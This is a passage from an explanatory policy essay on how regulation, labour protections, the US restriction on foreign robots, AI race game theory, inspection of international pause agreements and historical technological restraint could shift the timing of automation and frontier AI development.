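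By 2030, East Coast ports will be 37 years behind Rotterdam in automation, but the union isn't responsible for the whole delay. Automated terminals are expensive and have not always been more productive than ordinary ones, so some American ports would have kept their workers anyway. Automation could spread in 2030 if employers were free to introduce it, but the union will presumably ask for the same protection again.

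Safety standards restrict robots for a different reason. ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, which its drafters revised in 2025, offers two ways for a robot to work near people without a fence. It can keep its distance and stop before anyone reaches it, or it can move so gently that a collision wouldn't injure anyone. The distance in the first case is roughly

d = 1.6 × (r + s) + v × r + b

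where 1.6 metres a second is a person's assumed walking speed, r is the time the robot takes to react, s is the time it takes to stop, v is its own speed and b is how far it travels while braking. A robot that moves at one metre a second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and stops in another 0.5, over 25 centimetres, needs about 1.8 metres of clear space, plus a margin for sensor errors.

A warehouse can provide that much space, but a nurse can't lift a patient from 1.8 metres away. A robot nurse would therefore have to meet the limits on force while carrying a heavy person. Two-legged robots also fall over when the usual emergency stop cuts their power. ISO has been drafting a separate standard for robots that have to balance. Until there is one, customers will tend to keep humanoids in cages, as they do with Agility's Digit. A good standard could later speed up sales by giving employers and insurers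 something to check robots against.

Licensing laws reserve some work for people with particular qualifications. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists may still use AI for notes and scheduling. American airlines must have at least two pilots on every flight, however good the autopilot is. European regulators studied letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise and concluded in 2025 that they could not yet show it to be as safe as flying with two.

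Laws that require a human to approve an AI's work usually slow automation without stopping it. A doctor who only has to approve AI diagnoses can handle many more patients, but the number of doctors can't fall to zero until the law changes.

Governments could also delay job losses without restricting machines. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and insurance for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs. He accepts that these would make the economy less efficient, but expects AI's productivity gains to make up for this. In medicine, however, he worries that regulation causes too much delay. A new drug typically spends seven to eight years with regulators, and he wants them to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and trials.

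### The American restriction on foreign robots

The US restriction on foreign robots is narrower than a full ban. A full ban could keep nearly all humanoids out of the country, since Chinese companies built about 95% of those shipped in the first half of 2026.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve most electronic devices before anyone can import or sell them. On July 28, 2026, it added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to the list of equipment it may not approve. In its public notice, the FCC (2026) cited dependence on foreign suppliers and the risk that foreign governments could spy through the robots or take control of them. It did not cite protecting jobs as a reason. The Department of War can exempt particular models.

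| | Restricted | Not restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Type of machine | Connected ground robots over 4.4 pounds that can move around, such as humanoids, robot dogs, warehouse vehicles and robot vacuums | Fixed industrial arms, cars, drones, medical devices, underwater vehicles |
| Model | New models, and changes to old ones that need fresh approval | Models approved before July 28, 2026, including newly made units |
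| Buyer | Companies and households | The federal government |

Cars and drones fall under separate rules. *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the definitions, and a fact sheet by the FCC (2026) gives the exemptions for older models and federal buyers. The exclusion of fixed arms matters a great deal because, according to the International Federation of Robotics, they do most of the work that robots do in factories today.

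Whether a robot counts as "foreign" depends on where a company makes it, not who owns the company. A domestic robot must be made in the United States, and American parts must account for more than 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. A robot that Figure designed in California and built in China would be foreign. However, Morrison Foerster notes that the rule on parts doesn't apply to commercially available off-the-shelf products. An American factory might therefore be able to build a standard model largely from Chinese motors, though a new robot may not have sold enough to qualify for the exemption.

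American robot makers had lobbied for months for action against cheap Chinese humanoids, according to Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots also hits US firms*. For now, Americans use those humanoids almost entirely for research and entertainment, so the FCC's ban protects few workers. It has already caused trouble for Intel. *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company told the FCC its foreign-made automated vehicles were essential to making chips and had no domestic substitute, and that in October it got a one-year waiver to keep updating them.

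In IDC's worst case, the restriction would last until 2030. American shipments of humanoids would then be 41% below its earlier forecast in 2027 and 58% below in 2030, and 2030 revenue would be nearly four-fifths lower than expected. (Ganglani quotes a later IDC post that applies the 58% to revenue instead.) Commercial robots would be 43% below forecast in 2030 and household cleaning robots 18% below. The often-quoted loss of $6 billion covers all three categories.

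A market that is 58% smaller than expected sounds like a disaster, but in a fast-growing industry it amounts to a fairly short delay. If a rule leaves a share f of the expected shipments and the industry grows by a fraction g each year, the delay in years is

log(1/f) / log(1 + g)

With f at 0.42, the United States would be about 15 months late if shipments doubled every year, and 3.3 years late if they grew 30% a year.

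The restriction would hardly delay the rest of the world. IDC expects Chinese makers to redirect robots to Europe and leaves its forecast for China almost unchanged. In September, after the restriction had begun, IDC raised its worldwide forecast for 2030.

### Policies that bring automation forward

China's government has been trying to speed up the development of robots. In 2023 its industry ministry set targets of mass-producing humanoid robots by 2025 and building a reliable supply chain for them by 2027. In 2025 the government announced a venture fund for robotics, AI and other technologies that it hoped would attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years. China already has more than half of the world's industrial robot installations, according to The Robot Report. But subsidies also attract imitators, and in November 2025 China's planning agency warned that the country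 had more than 150 humanoid companies, many with similar products.

Public purchasing helps shorten the wait by giving robot makers customers before their robots are good enough for ordinary employers. The government centres that use humanoids to collect training data could matter most, because there are still too few recordings to train robots on. If state-funded recordings bring the necessary skills forward by a year, they could offset the delay from many local bans.

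Clear liability rules let companies and insurers estimate what an accident will cost. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed company responsible for how an approved self-driving car drives, and protects the person in the car from prosecution for the car's mistakes. In the United States, juries decide much of the liability case by case. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance system. A large verdict can slow a company as much as a permit requirement can, but it also gives an advantage to the company with the safest cars.

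Ageing adds pressure to automate, even without government action. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries that age faster adopt more industrial robots, because they run short of middle-aged manual workers. Japan legalised driverless services on approved routes in April 2023 and a year later capped lorry drivers' overtime at 960 hours a year, which worsened its driver shortage. Unions have less reason to oppose machines that fill jobs nobody applies for. Opposition may therefore last longest in places with plenty of young workers, where robots also save less money because wages are often low.

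### Whether local bans change the world date

Rules on use can't directly change the date of full automation of labour as the surveys define it, because that definition requires only that machines *could* do the work. New York's refusal doesn't affect whether a car can drive itself. Rules do affect deployment, but how much depends on whether the question is when machines will do most work somewhere or all work everywhere.

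The date when machines first do most work somewhere depends on the most permissive places. Waymo grew in Phoenix and then in San Francisco while New York refused to allow it, and container terminals automated in Rotterdam while American dockworkers resisted automation. A ban delays that date only if it covers so much of the market that companies earn less, collect less data and improve their machines more slowly. If bans removed a fifth of the world's demand for robots, the formula above implies that an industry doubling every year would fall about four months behind, and one growing 30% a year would fall about ten months behind.

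The date when machines do all work everywhere depends on the slowest country. Suppose that each of 50 countries has a 5% chance of protecting a given occupation for a decade after machines could take it over. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Governments copy one another, so the true figure would be lower, but it rises again because there are many occupations a country might protect. At least one country will probably still be protecting taxi drivers, pharmacists, dockworkers or some other occupation long after machines have taken over most work.

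Protecting jobs from automation also works better when the work has to be done locally. Minneapolis could keep its taxi drivers, because nobody can import a taxi ride. It would struggle to keep its bookkeepers, because their clients could send the accounts to a firm in another state that uses AI. Plumbing and nursing are also local, and they are among the hardest jobs for robots. Bans on automating them would cause little delay at first, while robots still couldn't do the work well, but could then keep people in those jobs for as long as voters wanted.

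A few regulators acting together could have a much larger effect than any city. An airline can't fly from New York to Paris with one pilot unless both the American and European authorities allow it, and most other countries follow their lead. If the large economies agreed on similar rules for hospitals or lorries, companies would have few big markets left in which to prove that their machines were safe.

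## Whether companies and states have reason to slow down

Companies and states have reason to slow AI down together if they think the danger is serious and can check that their rivals have slowed too. If they think the danger is slight, each does better by racing, whatever the others do. In late 2026 the United States could probably pause alone for six months to a year before China caught up. A pause of that length is enough for the milder proposals, but not for the many years of slowdown that some researchers want.

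### A race between two players

Katja Grace, who also led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, describes the race as a game in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Two players each choose whether to build powerful AI, and a player who builds loses 1 unit. If either builds, there is a chance p that the AI destroys everything, and both lose 10. If the world survives and only one player has built, that player takes 10 from the other. The average result is 9 − 20p for a player who builds alone and −1 − 10p for each player if both build. A player who holds back alone always loses 10, either to the AI or to the rival.

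| | 10% risk of disaster | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build while the rival holds back | 7 | −1 | −10 |
| Both build | −2 | −6 | −10.5 |
| Hold back while the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

At a 10% risk, a player does better by building, whether the rival holds back (7 against 0) or builds (−2 against −10). Both players therefore build and get −2, although both would get 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 50% risk, a player should still build if it expects the rival to build, but does better by holding back if it is sure the rival will too, so the obstacle is a lack of trust. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma ends at a risk of 45%, and above 90% a player should hold back even if the rival builds.

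Grace invented the payoffs, so the 45% has no special meaning. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general rule. If nobody counts the cost of building, a mutual pause is stable once the risk exceeds

W / (W + D)

where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad disaster would be. If the two are equal, the risk has to exceed 50%. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10% is enough. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates they may be in a game of trust. One reader replied that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing might value winning enormously, which would raise the threshold.

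Katzke and Futerman (2024) also call the race a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could provoke a war between great powers. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, are less hopeful, partly because their model for RAND assumes that one of two countries will certainly build AGI. In the model, the countries can choose only whether to cut corners. So whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on whether the countries could all choose not to build AGI.

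### Leaders and followers

A country that is behind has less reason to pause than one that is ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when a state should pause if its rival pauses too:

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × q − 1

C is the harm from losing control of superintelligence, relative to the value of winning safely. W is now the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s is the chance that a winner who races avoids catastrophe, which the paper puts at 85%. q is the probability that the rival would win if both sides behaved alike, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

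If the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, two equal states can both pause once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one state has an 88% chance of winning, that leader should pause once catastrophe is 1.4 times as bad, even if the follower keeps racing. The follower should pause only once it is at least 3.6 times as bad. Between those two values, a cautious leader stops and the follower tries to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also reports that falling behind led players to develop AI less safely.

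### More rivals, and what they know of each other

Caution becomes harder with more than two competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a random level of ability and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, and the fastest team wins. The more careful the winner was, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

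If no team knows any team's ability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is how much they hate losing to each other and µ is how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If every team knows everyone's ability, the chance is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). Both formulas apply when µ is small. When e and µ are both 1, the formulas give the following risks.

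| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's ability | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone knows every team's ability | 67% | 83% |

Knowing rivals' abilities increases the danger because a leader who sees a rival close behind abandons most precautions to stay ahead. If hostility (e) falls to 0.5, the risk with two teams drops to zero when nobody knows the teams' abilities, and to 42% when everybody does. These figures illustrate the argument and are not forecasts, but in late 2026 more than five companies are competing, and they publish test scores that show rivals roughly where they stand.

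Inspection could add to the danger because it shows each side how capable its rival is. But the teams in this model can't make agreements. If an agreement is possible, inspectors can confirm that a rival has stopped, and that may be worth the added danger. Inspectors could reduce that danger by reporting only whether each side is complying.

### How to make cheating unprofitable

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds inspection to a game between two countries. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while its rival waits gets 3.2 and leaves the rival with 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, with probability q, the rival restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating then doesn't pay if

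2.5 ≥ (1 − q) × 3.2 + q × 1.0

which requires q to be at least 32%. Gan calculates this figure for inspection alone, and the same payoffs show how large other measures would have to be.

| Measure | What would remove the gain from cheating |
|---|---|
| Inspection alone | Inspectors catch 32% of cheats in time |
| Inspection with a penalty | They catch 20%, and each cheat they catch loses a further 1.3 |
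| Liability | The cheat expects to pay an extra 0.7 in damages |
| Shared profits | A country that wins alone gives up 22% of the prize |

Inspectors could thus miss 68% of cheats and still deter a country that thinks only about average payoffs. A cautious government would want much better inspection, because a country that cheated anyway would usually succeed. Even perfect inspection wouldn't guarantee a pause, because a country that expects its rival to race openly does better by racing too.

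Penalties and liability need a court or regulator with power over both sides, so they suit companies in one country better than the United States and China. Liability also can't deter the worst outcomes, since nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe. Amodei doesn't think liability alone will make AI safe, and Mowshowitz agrees. A country with superintelligence might also be strong enough to break a promise to share profits.

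### How far behind China is

In early December, the best model that anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). China is much further behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, though this compares single sites rather than national totals.

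The lag in quality can be short despite the shortage of chips because followers learn from leaders. This also means that a follower slows down when the leader stops. If diffusion of the leader's methods closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, and u is the ratio of progress from diffusion to progress from the follower's own research, the follower needs

ln(1 + u) / δ

months to catch a leader that has halted. Gan takes two figures from the AI Futures Project, a follower six months behind and 12 months to catch up, and infers that about 80% of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion. If a three-month lag works the same way, catching up takes about six months. The true figure could be higher, because the three months compares released models and American companies may have better ones in-house.

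### What inspectors would have to check

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to inspect. The draft treaty described earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have inspectors continuously check how declared sites use their chips, partly by measuring power, heat and network traffic. Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check well enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses round-the-clock surveillance of nuclear sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also suggests registering each chip's owner and location, and making chips that can run AI models but not train them.

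A country could still leave such an agreement suddenly and start racing with the chips it had kept. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification would probably still make an agreement more stable, because a country that cheated would struggle to build a large lead before anyone noticed. Research that needs few chips is a harder problem, because inspectors can count processors in a data centre but can't easily tell what a small team has learned about training methods.

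Inspection also has to improve as a pause goes on, because a secret project can catch up faster if countries keep buying chips. In Gan's example, the time a follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors must then find cheating sooner, which costs more, and after about 19 months the countries no longer think the agreement is worthwhile. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it makes agreement impossible from the start. Plan A would pause frontier development for five years, so it would need cheaper inspection or a limit on new chips.

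If the follower had as many chips as the leader, it would catch up in only 4.4 months, and no agreement would work at Gan's starting cost. China's shortage of chips therefore makes a deal easier to enforce, but Chinese leaders may not want a deal that keeps them behind.

### Can the United States slow down alone?

Amodei's plan includes continued export controls and an agreement with China. Amodei has also welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But Lifland notes that the November essay says little about international coordination and seems to imply that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. The AI Futures Project expects it would take many years to reduce the risks that much, and it thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

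Gan's simulations suggest that the disagreement matters little for the first year of a pause but a great deal after that. They assume an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. A one-year pause lowers this to 29% if only the leader pauses and 27% if both do. If the leader pauses alone for longer, the follower overtakes it. A joint pause can continue, and a two-year one lowers the risk to 7%. These results assume that whichever country finishes first can stop the other's AI from causing a disaster. If it can't, the risk after a two-year joint pause is still 79%.

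Amodei also wants to slow China down and supports three bills to do so. In Gan's model, halving the spread of methods from leader to follower lengthens the time the follower needs to catch up from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. The United States could therefore gain at most about a year for safety research by acting alone, not five.

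Some political leaders are calling for an international agreement. On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027 (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Both are invitations to negotiate, so they don't yet give any country a way to check on its rivals.

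### Whether the companies mean it

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Musk replied "Dario is right" and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down (Gibson 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Companies would behave this way if each were willing to slow down provided the others did.

The companies would also behave this way if they wanted rules that protected them from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it wouldn't burden small start-ups. But a speed limit could make it harder for a smaller company to overtake the leaders once it got close. The companies' possible self-interest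 is a good reason for somebody else to write the rules, but it doesn't determine whether the rules would work.

Other critics think Anthropic is doing too little. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety on November 18 called it "not a safe AI company", because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to the centre's newsletter. Amodei defends the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which good practices attract staff and rivals copy those practices to compete for the same people. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that a company can set a good example from second place.

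### The argument that nobody can prevent full automation

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, think such efforts can only delay the outcome. The argument of Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, has four steps:

1. People invent a technology soon after it becomes possible, whoever they are.
2. Societies can't give up a technology that brings quick, overwhelming advantages and has no good substitute.
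3. AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that only helps them.
4. A country that refuses such AI will fall far behind, so all work will eventually become automated.

Their evidence on invention is mostly cases of simultaneous discovery. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on different continents, and two inventors filed for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Such cases show that no single inventor was essential, but they don't show that invention comes quickly. Grace's counterexample is penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould kills bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

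Barnett and colleagues argue that societies can't refuse a powerful technology, citing nuclear weapons, which countries built despite efforts to stop them. But after eighty years only nine countries have them, although many more could have built them. Kulveit adds in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that humanity may become better at acting together, a possibility the argument leaves out.

The claim about replacing workers is stronger. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, but a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. The risk of catastrophe doesn't weaken this claim much, because a cleaning robot is very unlikely to destroy the world. States may therefore have good reason to stop superintelligence but little reason to stop the robots. Drago argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can still steer which technologies come first.

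Even if every step of Barnett and colleagues' argument is right, it hardly affects the date. They accept that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and a thirty-year delay would be consistent with everything they say.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace argues that people slow down valuable technologies all the time, mostly without treaties. The historical record supports this, but only a few of the delays were worldwide.

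| Technology | How long | Where | By what means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Since 1987 in Italy; Germany decided in 2011 and closed its last reactors in 2023 | Some countries | Referendum, government decisions, local protest |
| Genetically modified crops | No new EU approvals from 1998 to 2004, and few crops grown since | Mostly Europe | Slow approvals, and national bans since 2015 |
| Human cloning | About 30 years since Dolly the sheep | Almost everywhere | National laws and scientists' own norms |
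| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) | Since 1974 | Almost everywhere | Opposition from scientists and activists |

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries without nuclear power lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year by forgoing it. But the technology survived because France and China kept building reactors. Genetically modified crops also survived resistance in some places. American farmers plant modified varieties on more than 90% of their maize and soya fields, and Europe imports modified soya for its animals. If AI follows this pattern, some countries will automate decades late without delaying the first to automate.

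Cloning is a better precedent for worldwide restraint. Barnett and colleagues reply that a cloned child would take decades to give any country an advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence. This is a good objection, because AI brings gains within months. They also say countries could give up nuclear power because they had coal and gas. Geoengineering is harder for them to explain. AI Impacts estimates it would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet opposition has stopped even the experiments. But those gains are distant and would go to the whole world, whereas a company that automates bookkeeping keeps much of the profit.

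In none of these cases did the world hold back a technology that offered both fast private profit and military value, as a long halt to AI would require. Restraint is easier with AI in one respect, because few companies can make or afford the necessary chips. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* also argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can prevent the spread of something that already exists. By that reasoning, governments could hold back future models, but it is too late to stop firms from automating work with today's models.

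### What a delay would cost

A delay would postpone medical advances. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Caution has led to deaths before. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. A delay could also have a large economic cost. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year.

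Whether a delay is worth this depends on how much risk it removes. Lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million of today's 8 billion people on average. About 60 million people die each year, so a one-year delay that achieved this would be worthwhile even if AI could have prevented every death that year. If the delay didn't make AI any safer, or only kept robots from working in kitchens, people would lose the benefits and get no protection. Under most proposals, people could keep using existing AI, so they would lose only part of the benefits.

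A slowdown could increase the risk if it put less careful developers in the lead. Grace's essay reports the worry that pressure to slow down works best on the most careful companies. In reply, it describes a model in which a careful player faces a rival racing at full speed, and unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom. The careful player still does best by putting all its effort into safety, because half of that work also makes the rival's AI safer. This holds only if the rival adopts the research.

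Gan's simulations suggest that the design of the slowdown matters most. If only the leader slows down, requiring its researchers to use older models raises the worldwide risk of catastrophe from 80% to 87%, because the follower catches up just as AI becomes most dangerous. Letting the leader use only 5% of its computing power to make AI more capable, with 25% for safety research, lowers the risk to 41%. Amodei's waiting period, though much shorter, resembles the rule on older models, so a government acting alone would probably do better to limit computing power in this way.
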